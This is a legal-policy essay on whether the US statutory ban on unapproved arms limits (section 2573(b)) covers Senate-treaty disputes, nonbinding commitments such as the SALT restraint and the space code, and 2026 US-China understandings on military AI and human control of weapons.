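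However, the Senate got its preferred rule into law for one treaty, the ABM Treaty. Senator John Warner of Virginia sponsored the 1994 rule on substantive changes to that treaty, and it became section 232 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1995. Both houses passed the rule and President Clinton signed it, so it had legal force that the Senate's declarations lacked. Congress could still have made an exception by passing another law.

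### The Flank Document and the ABM Treaty's new members

The Senate's insistence on treaties led to a confrontation in 1997. The CFE Treaty limited how many tanks and other heavy weapons Russia could keep on the northern and southern edges of Europe, known as the flanks. Russia wanted to keep more weapons there, partly because of the war in Chechnya. In May 1996 the treaty's members signed the Flank Document, which removed some districts from the restricted area and gave Russia until May 1999 to meet the limits.

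The Clinton administration did not plan to send the document to the Senate, because it did not regard it as an amendment to the treaty. Senate leaders disagreed and made its submission one of their conditions for a vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Clinton gave in and submitted it in April 1997. In the May 14 debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997), Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and Joe Biden, its senior Democrat, both treated the document as a change to the treaty that needed the Senate's consent. The Senate approved it unanimously that day.

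The ban on arms limits probably did not require this vote, because the document mainly relaxed restrictions on Russia and Ukraine and did not set new limits on American forces. The senators relied mostly on the Senate's constitutional role in making treaties, which can extend beyond the ban. A president whose agreement satisfies section 2573(b), or falls outside it, may therefore still face the argument that the Constitution requires the Senate's consent.

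The more divisive issue was the administration's agreement to replace the Soviet Union in the ABM Treaty with Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Spring reports that in November 1996 the White House told congressional leaders that Clinton intended to carry out this and another ABM agreement without the Senate's consent. The Senate responded with condition 9 of its resolution on the Flank Document, which barred Clinton from completing ratification until he promised to submit to the Senate any agreement adding parties to the ABM Treaty.

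Warner argued that turning a treaty between two countries into one among five was a substantive change, and that section 232 therefore required a treaty. Each new party could block amendments that the United States might want to build better missile defences. Strom Thurmond, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, added that the new parties would not have equal rights, because only some of them could deploy a missile defence system. He also warned that former Soviet republics that stayed out of the treaty could build as many defences as they liked.

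Biden thought the new agreement only settled which countries had inherited the Soviet Union's obligations. Like the Office of Legal Counsel in June 1996, he considered this a decision for the president. He also pointed out that former Soviet republics had joined the INF and CFE treaties without a separate Senate vote.

Carl Levin, a Democrat from Michigan, argued that if new parties to the ABM Treaty needed the Senate's consent, many other agreements might be in doubt. He put into the Congressional Record (1997) a list of 35 agreements outside arms control, on subjects from incidents at sea to taxation, that the United States had continued with Ukraine by diplomatic note. He called condition 9 "probably unconstitutional".

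Both sides could draw on general American practice. According to the Justice Department (2009), the United States assumed that Soviet treaty rights and obligations had passed to the successor states unless a treaty's terms or purpose required a different result. Biden could rely on this general rule, while Warner and Thurmond could argue that the ABM Treaty was an exception because it was built around a balance between two countries. Warner and Thurmond had the better argument on whether the change was substantive, since adding parties with a veto would have made the treaty harder to amend. But that does not settle whether Congress can take the decision away from the president.

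Clinton promised to submit the succession agreement to the Senate, but "without prejudice to the legal principles involved". In the same statement, which Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Adoption of CFE Flank Document* (1997) reproduces, he said that the agreement made no substantive change to the ABM Treaty and that condition 9 addressed a matter reserved to the president. He left office without sending the agreement to the Senate, and the issue became moot when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. The Senate had stopped Clinton from putting the agreement into effect alone, although it had not won the constitutional argument.

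### The Moscow Treaty and New START

President George W. Bush also came under pressure to use a treaty. In November 2001 he announced that the United States would reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. He suggested that he and President Vladimir Putin did not need a formal agreement, but Russia wanted one. In March 2002 Biden and Helms wrote jointly to Secretary of State Colin Powell, insisting that any binding agreement on these cuts should go to the Senate as a treaty. Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty that May, and the Senate approved it in 2003 by 95 votes to none.

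The Moscow Treaty shows that senators from both parties would defend the treaty route, even for an agreement that almost nobody in the Senate opposed. But it is not evidence that the ban required the Senate's consent, because a joint resolution would also have satisfied the ban.

When the Senate consented to New START in 2010, it used stronger language than in its earlier declarations, which had mostly described what the Senate itself intended to approve. The Congressional Research Service quotes the New START resolution as stating that further arms reduction agreements "may be made only" under the treaty power. This sounds like a rule for the president, and it excludes the alternative that Congress had written into the Act, approval by statute.

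### Why the declarations matter even though they cannot change the law

The Senate cannot repeal part of a statute by itself, so only a new law could remove the exception for legislation from section 2573(b). In 1994, after two of the Senate's declarations, Congress rewrote the ban but kept the exception, and the Senate voted for the new law.

A Senate resolution also cannot take away powers that the Constitution gives to the president. Clinton made this point in 1997 about the binding conditions on the Flank Document, and it applies even more clearly to a declaration that is not presented as binding. A president who made a significant arms agreement with the approval of both houses would therefore comply with section 2573(b), whatever the Senate had declared.

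A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate if all 100 senators vote. A joint resolution needs only a simple majority there, but opponents can usually delay it indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to end debate. In practice, the statutory route may therefore save the president only seven Senate votes, and it also requires a majority in the House.

Suppose 63 senators support an arms agreement. It would fail as a treaty by four votes, but as a joint resolution it would have three more than the 60 votes needed to end debate. If four of those senators voted against the resolution because they believed arms limits should always be treaties, it would fail too, with 59 votes. The president would have to persuade them that the agreement mattered more than the Senate's claim to approve arms limits as treaties.

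Senators who object to the form of an agreement can also hold up other business, as they did with the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Flank Document. A president may then decide that submitting a treaty is easier than fighting over procedure, or may look for a promise that needs no vote. When officials and experts discussed keeping New START's limits after the treaty expired in 2026, the Congressional Research Service noted that a nonbinding commitment might not need Senate action.

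## Can a president limit arms through promises that are not legally binding?

A president can probably limit American arms through a nonbinding commitment without the approval of the Senate or Congress. Section 2573(b) covers only action that would "obligate" the United States, and a promise without legal force leaves the country free to abandon it. Presidents of both parties have made or considered such promises since the early 1960s. Some members of Congress have objected, but Congress has never clearly extended the law to cover nonbinding commitments.

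The objection has some merit, because a nonbinding promise can restrain the armed forces as much as a treaty does. If the navy cuts up a missile submarine to keep such a promise, a later president can abandon the promise in a day, but replacing the submarine would take years and need money from Congress.

A president can often retire old weapons or keep ships in port for the United States' own reasons, as long as no law requires otherwise. It would be odd if telling Russia about such a decision made it illegal. Cases are harder when the president acts because another country has offered something in return, since arms treaties also work through such exchanges.

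| Promise | Form | Did anyone in Congress invoke the ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, 1963 | A policy statement, which a UN resolution endorsed | Yes, in questions during a House debate |
| Stay within the SALT limits, 1982 to 1986 | A presidential policy that depended on Soviet restraint | Yes, in a letter from three senators |
| Withdraw and dismantle shorter-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Separate American and Soviet announcements | No known objection |
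| Follow a code of conduct in space, 2011 to 2012 | A proposed voluntary code | Yes, and Congress restated the ban for outer space |
| Keep New START's limits, 2025 to 2026 | A Russian offer that the United States did not formally answer | No known objection |

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

In July 1962 President Kennedy asked his advisers to explore a ban on nuclear weapons in space that would not depend on inspections, according to a chronology by Black, Khan and Young. William Foster of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed a ban to the Soviet foreign minister that October. At first the two governments announced, without signing a treaty, that they did not intend to put nuclear weapons into orbit. In 1963 the UN General Assembly urged all countries to refrain from putting them there.

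William Stinson questioned this pledge in the House in November 1963, and Thomas Morgan defended it as a mere statement of policy. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Outer Space Treaty* describes the UN resolution as a step towards the 1967 treaty, which made the restraint legally binding. President Johnson sent the treaty to the Senate for a vote, but the earlier pledge did not go to one. This fits Morgan's view, although the treaty also covered many other subjects and Johnson might have wanted the Senate's support anyway.

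Kennedy and Johnson used the same method for other restraints. Bunn and Rhinelander list paired announcements of lower military budgets and reduced production of nuclear weapons material, as well as withdrawals of some troops from East and West Germany. The troop withdrawals were secret, so most members of Congress would have had no chance to object.

### Reagan and the SALT limits

In May 1980, while running for president, Ronald Reagan argued that the ban applied even to voluntary restraint. He said the United States should not observe President Carter's SALT II treaty before ratification, because doing so would violate "article 33" (presumably section 33) of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act.

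As president, Reagan did what he had called illegal when he decided in 1982 that the United States would not "undercut" SALT II or the expired SALT I Interim Agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He explained in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1986) that he disliked both agreements but wanted to encourage serious negotiations on arms reductions.

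The Senate Foreign Relations Committee supported the policy in a joint resolution, which the administration backed. The Washington Times reported that four senators who usually supported Reagan, including Jesse Helms, had written to warn him of the constitutional consequences. Opponents feared that the resolution would in effect ratify SALT II by a simple majority. Section 33 allowed approval by legislation, so if both houses had passed the resolution and Reagan had signed it, he could have argued that even a binding promise to keep the limits complied with the section.

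Three Republican senators later quoted Reagan's 1980 statement to him in *Letter to Ronald Reagan from James A. McClure, Malcolm Wallop, Steve Symms*. The letter was about whether he should keep observing SALT II or let it lapse at the end of 1985, when it would have expired if the Senate had approved it.

By then the policy affected American forces. Reagan had a Poseidon missile submarine dismantled, which the White House described as going "the extra mile" in *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on Soviet and United States Compliance* (1986). In June 1986 The Christian Science Monitor's *Understanding the forces behind the SALT II controversy* reported that scrapping two Poseidons kept the country within the SALT II limits. If a treaty had required these steps, the Senate would have voted on it first.

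Reagan could also end the policy without anyone's permission. In May 1986 he announced that he would base weapons decisions on the Soviet threat and American military needs instead of the SALT II terms. The United States exceeded the treaty's limits on November 28, when the Air Force put into service its 131st B-52 bomber equipped with nuclear cruise missiles.

Forty-seven Democratic and 10 Republican senators then signed a letter urging Reagan to return to the SALT II limits and calling the breach an invitation to the Soviet Union to break them too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *57 Senators Urge Reagan to Return to Limits of SALT II*. In October 1987 the Senate voted 55 to 44 to keep alive a proposal that would have forced Reagan to observe key parts of SALT II, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes for Compliance With SALT II* (1987). Neither majority would have been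 large enough to approve the treaty itself.

Reagan's 1980 argument was weak if it rested on compliance alone, because a country can follow a rule without having a duty to do so. It was stronger if it rested on Carter's signature, because signing a treaty creates a duty not to defeat its purpose, which the OLC had relied on in 1972. But that duty ends once a country makes clear that it does not intend to join the treaty, and Reagan had called SALT II "fatally flawed". He also made his policy conditional on Soviet conduct and American security, which makes it look more like a choice than an obligation.

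### The 1991 announcements

President George H. W. Bush's 1991 cuts were much larger than Reagan's but seem to have caused less legal controversy. Bush cut shorter-range nuclear weapons, took long-range bombers off alert and cancelled several missile programmes. Mikhail Gorbachev took Soviet bombers and some 500 long-range missiles off alert. Bunn and Rhinelander thought the announcements lawful and mention no objection in Congress based on the ban.

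The two sides had not agreed on inspections, so the United States could not tell how many of the withdrawn Soviet warheads Russia had dismantled. Walter Slocombe, a senior Pentagon official, later reported that Russia had made far less progress than the United States and probably had about ten times as many shorter-range nuclear weapons. Because the two sides had only made announcements and had not signed a treaty, the United States could not accuse Russia of a violation and could only complain or change its own policy.

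In 1996 the Senate set terms for similar cuts in long-range weapons. Russia had not yet approved START II, so the Senate attached a condition to its own consent in case Russia never did. If the president still wanted to go below the START I limits, he would first have to consult the Senate and tell it that the cuts were in the national interest, but he would not need a treaty or a vote. Bunn and Rhinelander concluded that the condition limited such cuts but did not rule them out.

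The same resolution repeated the Senate's declaration in favour of treaties. The senators evidently distinguished between a binding agreement and reductions that each country chose to make, even when each expected the other to reduce its arms too.

### The dispute over a space code

The most direct dispute over nonbinding arms limits was about a code of conduct for outer space, which the European Union proposed in 2008. Its supporters wanted countries to limit debris, avoid collisions and warn each other of hazards. In February 2011, 37 senators told Secretary of State Hillary Clinton in a letter that the code could restrict American military activities in space, including space-based missile defences and anti-satellite weapons.

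The senators did not cite the ban, but The Daily Signal, a website founded by the Heritage Foundation, urged them to. It argued that joining the code without the Senate's consent would violate section 2573. Its summary of the law left out the word "obligate" and the option of approval by Congress, so it did not address the main counterargument.

In January 2012 Clinton announced that the United States would help negotiate an international space code. She promised not to join one that "in any way constrains our national security-related activities in space", according to The Washington Times' *Space Code Push Back* (2012). But Representative Mike Turner of Ohio, who chaired the House subcommittee on strategic forces, objected in *Turner Statement on the Administration's Intention to Sign onto EU Code* (2012). Citing an analysis by the military's Joint Staff, he argued that a supposedly nonbinding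 code would still affect military operations and that the president probably lacked the authority to impose it without Congress.

Turner and three other Republicans then wrote to President Obama. The Space Review's *Congressional opposition to a Code of Conduct for space* points out that they did not directly deny his power to sign a nonbinding code. They worried that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would have to issue binding regulations to carry it out. They also worried that the code could become the basis for a later arms control regime that bound the United States without a vote in Congress.

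Regulations do not bring the code within the ban. A regulation can bind officials and companies under American law without giving any foreign country a legal claim, and a later administration can repeal it.

The worry about a later regime is more serious, because a widely followed practice can become customary international law if countries come to believe that the law requires it. *"Soft law" as an Impediment to the Regulation of Space Activities* (Beard, 2014) describes the Obama administration's dilemma. Officials told Congress that the code would not be binding, but they also wanted it to establish norms strong enough to isolate "rogue actors". The more they succeeded, the more the norms might come to resemble law. But signing the code would have been only one early step in that process, so it is hard to say that the signature itself would "obligate" the United States.

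Nextgov's *Lawmaker bashes proposed space code of conduct* (2012) reported that Gregory Schulte, the Pentagon official responsible for space policy, told a House hearing in March that the proposed code was "not arms control by the back door". The House was considering a defence bill that would have barred spending to carry out an international agreement on space unless the Senate or Congress had approved it. The Space Review's *Separation of powers battle over a space code of conduct heats up* describes the White House's threat of a veto. The White House also warned that the provision would lead other governments to think that the United States regarded the code as legally binding.

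Congress passed a milder version, which became law in January 2013. The text, in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 51—National and Commercial Space Programs* (2015), restates the ban for American forces and armaments "in outer space". It then sets separate requirements for a "non-legally binding international agreement" on a space code:

- The administration must brief congressional committees regularly during negotiations.
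- When the United States signs, the president must certify that the code has no legally binding effect and provides no basis for limiting American activities in space.
- The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of national intelligence must certify that the code will have no militarily significant impact on military or intelligence activities in space.

This is probably the best evidence that the ban does not cover nonbinding commitments. Congress was aware of the ban and worried about a nonbinding code, yet it required briefings and certificates for the code instead of a vote. Those requirements would have made much less sense if the ban already covered such a code.

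One part of the law gives some support to the view that it covers nonbinding promises. If the United States signs a nonbinding code, agencies must give Congress 60 days' notice before any action that "will obligate" the country to limit its forces, armaments or "activities" in space. One could argue from this that Congress thought carrying out a nonbinding code could create an obligation. But the provision could also refer to a later binding agreement that grew out of the code, which Turner and his colleagues feared.

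The restatement also bears on whether a president can avoid the ban by relying on the Constitution alone. Section 2573(b) covers action "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act", but the 2013 version omits those words and begins "No action shall be taken that would obligate the United States". So for limits on American arms in outer space, a president cannot use the word "Act" to argue that the ban excludes action based only on the Constitution. Congress called the new text a restatement, which suggests that members thought the original ban was equally broad. A president's lawyers could reply that Congress knew how to remove the phrase and did so only for space.

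Obama signed the law but said this provision and several others could interfere with his constitutional authority over foreign relations. He promised to apply them in a way that avoided such interference. When Beard wrote in 2014, the United States still had not said it would sign the European draft.

### The end of New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026, and its terms did not allow another extension. On September 22, 2025, President Putin had offered to keep the main limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections. President Trump initially called it a good idea, but in January he reportedly said, "If it expires, it expires," and his administration never formally replied to the offer.

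Trump could have accepted by making a nonbinding commitment. The Congressional Research Service thought such a commitment might not need Senate action, despite the Senate's 2010 declaration, but it did not discuss section 2573(b). If "obligate" is read narrowly, the ban would not have required approval from the Senate or Congress.

A nonbinding extension could still have made a military difference. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that, without the limits, the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarine missiles over many months. It could also increase the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to as many as 800, though that would take longer. A one-year promise would mainly have delayed the submarine increase. By William Perry's standard of "many hundreds" of warheads, even that delay might have been militarily significant.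 The president might therefore have needed approval for a binding promise but not for a political one with the same limits.

Some opponents worried that one extension would lead to others. The Congressional Research Service quotes the argument that a deal could "create a political dynamic in which recurring renewals become expected". Supporters replied that the Pentagon could use the year to prepare for an increase. Both arguments were about whether the promise was wise, and neither depended on the ban.

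Just before New START expired, American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal understanding to observe it for six months. Liang notes in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026) that Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussions but American officials did not. Trump wrote on the day of expiry that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". On February 11, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. He thought the Americans were in no hurry to exceed them.

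At a Washington event on February 17, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, was asked whether the United States and Russia were quietly keeping to New START's limits. "I know of no such agreement," he replied, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. He added that the limits no longer bound the United States.

If Yeaw was right, the United States had not even made a political promise. Its forces could have remained within the old limits for months because adding warheads takes time, and the ban does not apply to a mere delay in deploying weapons. This may also explain why nobody in Congress seems to have invoked the ban. Members who opposed the limits had no deal to challenge. Democrats in both houses wanted restraint and introduced resolutions urging Trump not to increase the deployed arsenal.

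### How to tell whether a promise is binding

Under international law, whether a promise is legally binding depends mainly on whether the governments intended to create a legal obligation. Lawyers look for that intention in the wording of the text and the circumstances in which the governments made it.

Suppose the United States and Russia sign a document stating that each party "shall deploy no more than 1,550 warheads", with clauses on when it enters into force and how a party can withdraw. Almost any lawyer would call it binding. If the document instead stated that both sides "intend to deploy no more than 1,550 warheads" and that it creates no rights or obligations under international law, it would be a political commitment, even though the number is the same.

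The choice of verb can affect whether a text appears legally binding. In a December 2009 State Department cable cited by Beard, American diplomats objected to the frequent use of "shall" and "will" in the draft space code, which its drafters meant to be nonbinding. A clear statement that a text has no legal force is safer still, because State Department regulations otherwise presume that an agreement is binding.

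A document's title is a less reliable sign of whether it is binding, because governments use "memorandum of understanding" for both binding and non-binding texts. In 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled that the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, even though Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never intended to make one.

Even a public announcement can be binding. In 1974 the same court held that France was legally obliged to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because French leaders had publicly said the tests would end and the court thought they had meant to commit the country. No other government had to accept the promise or offer anything in return.

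This complicates Morgan's distinction between a policy statement and a commitment. A president who solemnly promised the world that the United States would never again deploy more than 1,000 warheads might create a legal obligation without signing anything, and the ban could then apply. The court was cautious about treating statements as legally binding. A president can also reduce the risk by describing a limit as current policy that depends on what other countries do, as Reagan did with SALT II.

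### What the president must report to Congress

Congress's reporting rules largely did not cover nonbinding promises until recently. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally required the Secretary of State to send Congress binding executive agreements within 60 days of their entry into force. In 2022 Congress extended the Act to "qualifying non-binding instruments". The secretary must now send Congress the texts of these instruments and of binding agreements completed in the previous month, every month.

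A nonbinding text qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy, or if the chair or the senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee writes to the secretary about it. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the text of the government's arrangements with El Salvador for detaining people removed from the United States, and the secretary later supplied it.

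The State Department judges a text's significance partly by whether it matters to relations with another country, creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, or interests Congress or the public. A written promise to keep New START's limits would almost certainly qualify, unless an exemption applied.

The secretary must also explain the legal authority for each text. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department cited the president's Article II power to represent the nation in foreign affairs for every nonbinding instrument it published through July 2026, including a June 2026 memorandum with Iran and a multilateral political understanding on military uses of AI. At least one appeals court has accepted that a president can make nonbinding commitments to foreign companies if they are consistent with the president's powers under domestic law. A nonbinding promise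 to Russia would therefore not let a president ignore a law requiring the navy to keep a certain number of ships.

An arms limit could still go unreported because the reporting rules exempt nonbinding instruments made under military or intelligence authorities. Nixon (2026) notes in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements in response to a lawsuit by three legal scholars.

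An unwritten understanding would also be hard to monitor. The Act requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but has no similar rule for nonbinding ones. Separate public announcements like those of 1991 might not count as instruments made "with" a foreign government, though Congress would know about them.

Reports that do reach Congress can arrive late. According to Nixon, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed 311 agreements and nonbinding instruments that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Nearly a third were reported late, and one agreement took almost five months to reach Congress. With a similar delay, Congress would not have seen the six-month understanding discussed in Abu Dhabi until it was nearly over.

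Courts may be more willing to enforce the reporting rules than the ban itself. On August 31, 2026, a federal judge allowed the publisher of *Lawfare*, a national security website, to continue its lawsuit over texts that the State Department had published late or not at all. The judge held that being denied information the law makes public can be enough of an injury to sue. Winning such a case would give the public the text, but it would not cancel the promise or require Congress to approve it.

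## Would limits on military AI fall under the ban?

Some limits on military AI would fall under section 2573(b), but probably fewer than the phrase "AI arms control" suggests. A binding promise never to field weapons that choose their own targets would almost certainly need approval from the Senate or Congress. A binding promise that only humans will decide on a nuclear launch probably would not, because it would not take away anything the armed forces are known to want. The understandings on AI that the United States and China reached in 2026 also seem to be outside the ban, because they create no legal obligation.

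### Which AI systems are armaments

"Armaments" most naturally means weapons. A reasonable starting point is the OLC's 1978 test of whether a programme was designed or intended for use as a weapon.

An autonomous weapon, such as a drone that picks its own targets, easily meets the test because it is a weapon regardless of what guides it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which sets its policy on autonomy in weapons, uses the term for a system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

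Arms control has often restricted the features of weapons as well as their numbers. START II would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The United States could have kept many of those missiles with one warhead each, and the treaty would still have limited its armaments. An agreement that banned a drone's targeting software but allowed the drone would less obviously limit armaments. But losing the ability to pick targets could weaken a drone as much as losing warheads would weaken a missile, particularly if an enemy is jamming the radio link to the drone's operator.

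**Targeting software** is harder to classify. It sorts through satellite images, radar data and intercepted messages and suggests targets to officers, but it does not fire weapons. It resembles intelligence work if it only produces a list for a planning meeting, but looks more like part of the weapon if it sends coordinates straight to a missile battery. The ABM Treaty offers some support for treating it as part of the weapon, because the treaty counted certain radars, along with interceptors and launchers, as components of a missile defence system.

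The ban also covers limits on the "Armed Forces", and a binding promise to remove targeting software from every headquarters might limit the forces even if the software is not an armament. But this argument could turn any restriction on military equipment into a limit on the armed forces, which would make the word "armaments" nearly redundant. A cautious president would still take the argument seriously if the forces had come to depend on the software.

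**AI in nuclear command** could help to detect an attack, plan a response, carry orders or, at the extreme, decide to launch. None of these systems is a weapon, though nuclear weapons are of little use without them. The effect of an agreement would depend on which of these uses it covered. The United States is not known to let AI decide on a launch, so it would give up little by promising not to. It could give up more by promising to remove AI from the analysis of warning data, if the software gave a president extra minutes to decide.

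**An office assistant** is the easiest system to exclude. Soldiers and officials use it to draft memos or summarise reports, much as an insurance company would, and nobody designed it as a weapon. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further and argue that it is a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons at all. They give the example of a single model that writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a phishing campaign at noon and helps to design proteins in the evening, with no change that an inspector could see. (A footnote credits the AI model Claude with writing most of the section that contains this argument.)

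Dodge and Hochberg were arguing against arms control for AI, not interpreting the ban, but their argument could help a president who wants to limit AI. If AI is not an armament, section 2573(b) does not apply, and the president has one less obstacle to overcome. They also do not keep to the distinction, referring elsewhere in the article to "artificial intelligence-based arms".

Their example does expose a weakness in the OLC's test. A model that drafts memos for the army might also search an enemy's networks for weaknesses, so the model's design does not settle whether it is a weapon. It makes more sense to apply the test to the use an agreement restricts. A promise that the armed forces will not use AI models for cyberattacks would look like an arms limit, at least to anyone who regards a cyberattack as a weapon, but a promise not to use the same models to write personnel reports would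 not.

### When a rule on use becomes a limit on weapons

Many proposals to limit military AI would require a human to make certain decisions, such as approving each strike, without removing any weapon. A president could argue that such a rule limits only conduct and therefore falls outside the ban, like the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea.

The laws of war support that argument up to a point. They forbid soldiers to attack civilians deliberately with a rifle or a guided missile, but they don't require an army to give up either weapon. Few people would call such a rule arms control. Rules of engagement, the orders in which commanders tell their own forces when they may fire, are even further from the ban. Commanders can change them overnight, and the orders alone give no foreign government a legal claim.

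Chemical weapons illustrate the difference between restricting a weapon's use and taking the weapon away. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of chemical weapons in war. The United States joined it in 1975 but kept a large stockpile, partly because it reserved the right to retaliate if an enemy used such weapons first. The Chemical Weapons Convention later required it to destroy the stockpile, and it finished in 2023. The Senate consented to both treaties, so neither tested whether the ban covers a restriction on use alone.

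The comparison doesn't hold for autonomous weapons because they are defined by how they are used. A rule against firing gas shells doesn't change what they are, but a drone that must wait for a person to approve each strike is no longer an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. A binding rule that a human must approve every strike would therefore have much the same effect as a ban on autonomous weapons, even though the text would refer only to conduct.

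If "limit" covers a promise to keep missile submarines in port, it should also cover a promise to keep the drones' autonomy turned off, which would take away the feature for which the armed forces bought the drones. A president's lawyers could reply that the drones would remain in the arsenal and that engineers could restore their autonomy by changing a setting. That describes the hardware accurately, but the United States would have promised not to change the setting.

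A rule requiring human approval would weaken a military's defences more when the fighting is faster. Suppose a warship detects 20 missiles 15 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second, so that they will arrive in 50 seconds. If one officer needs 10 seconds to check and approve each shot, the ship can answer five missiles in that time. Four officers working in parallel could approve 20 shots, but they would stop every missile only if they made no mistakes and the last shots still had time to hit. An automatic system could start firing at once. Navies have used guns that can do this since the 1980s, so a strict rule on human approval would affect existing defences as well as future drones.

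The same rule would make little difference to a slow operation. If officers spend two days planning a strike on a bridge, another ten seconds for approval makes no military difference. A binding rule that applied only to planned attacks on fixed targets might therefore limit the armed forces too little to meet the ban's threshold.

The wording of the rule matters too, because the vaguer the promise, the harder it is to show that it limits anything. "A human must approve each target" is strict. "A human must be able to stop the system" would let the ship fire automatically while an officer watched. "A human must be involved" could mean only that an officer switched the system on that morning, which is already true of an autonomous weapon.

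### What the United States and China agreed in September 2026

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Trump administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. The official American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the fact sheet as saying the dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The next exchange was due by November.

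Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments announced the incident channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it remained unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

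The ban would not apply to either arrangement even if the two governments had made it legally binding. Talking about risks does not reduce or limit anyone's weapons. The incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline to Moscow, and some commentators have compared it to a Cold War "red telephone". Having to warn China that an American AI system had malfunctioned would be embarrassing, but the United States could keep the system.

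The United States also probably did not mean to accept any legal duty. A fact sheet is one government's summary of a meeting, and the other government does not sign it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote after the summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which is hard to reconcile with an intention to create new international law.

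The two governments described even their agreement on terminology differently. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". When a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about this, a spokesperson replied only that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, according to Xinhua's report on the answer, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The spokesperson continued to call the technology artificial intelligence. Because the accounts differ over a name, a lawyer should be cautious about inferring a shared legal obligation from either one.

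### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Donald Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, in Shenzhen, and the reported result was much closer to the subject of the ban than before. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. He called the agreement very important and said competition between the two countries would not affect it.

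The official texts are again each side's own accounts. The American one is a White House fact sheet on Trump's trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026). The Chinese one is a report by the state news agency, Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*. Yang and Wang (2026) write in it that Xi called on the two countries to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. They present the remark about human control as Xi's own view of what the countries should do, not as something the two leaders had settled, and they mention no agreement on military decisions.

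Bessent may still be right, since official accounts leave things out and the leaders may have agreed on the point in conversation. But a legal obligation depends on what both governments intended, and the public evidence of a joint intention is mainly one American official's remarks in an interview. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

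American votes at the UN also make a legal commitment less likely. In November 2025 the United States voted against two resolutions on military AI in the General Assembly's disarmament committee (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The committee approved the general resolution 166 to 5. The American delegation objected that it risked creating "a global governance regime", although the United States had voted for a similar text in 2024. The other resolution, which passed 115 to 8, called on nuclear-armed countries to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. A government that refused to support even these nonbinding texts is unlikely to have accepted a binding version in conversation a year later.

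The Shenzhen understanding therefore seems to fall outside the ban because it does not "obligate" the United States. If it did, its scope would matter, and Bessent described that scope in more than one way. He first referred to "any military decisions", but in the same sentence he ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions". Later he spoke of not launching a "major military operation" without a human.

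| Version of the promise | Effect on American forces if binding | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| No major military operation without a human | Very little, since presidents and commanders already order such operations | Probably not |
| Some human involvement in any military decision that uses AI | Unclear, because switching a system on might count as involvement | Doubtful |
| Human approval of every AI-assisted strike | Would rule out autonomous weapons and slow some missile defences | Probably |

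Opponents in Congress could still object that a vague oral promise might become a firmer commitment. Yang and Wang report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call constructive strategic stability, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the plan included the promise with the word "shall" and an effective date, a president would find it harder to argue that the promise's form keeps it outside the ban.

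The present understanding may also escape the rules on reporting nonbinding instruments to Congress, since there may be no text to send.

### How earlier promises on military AI compare

The United States had made broader and more formal promises about military AI before 2026, and none of them needed approval under the ban.

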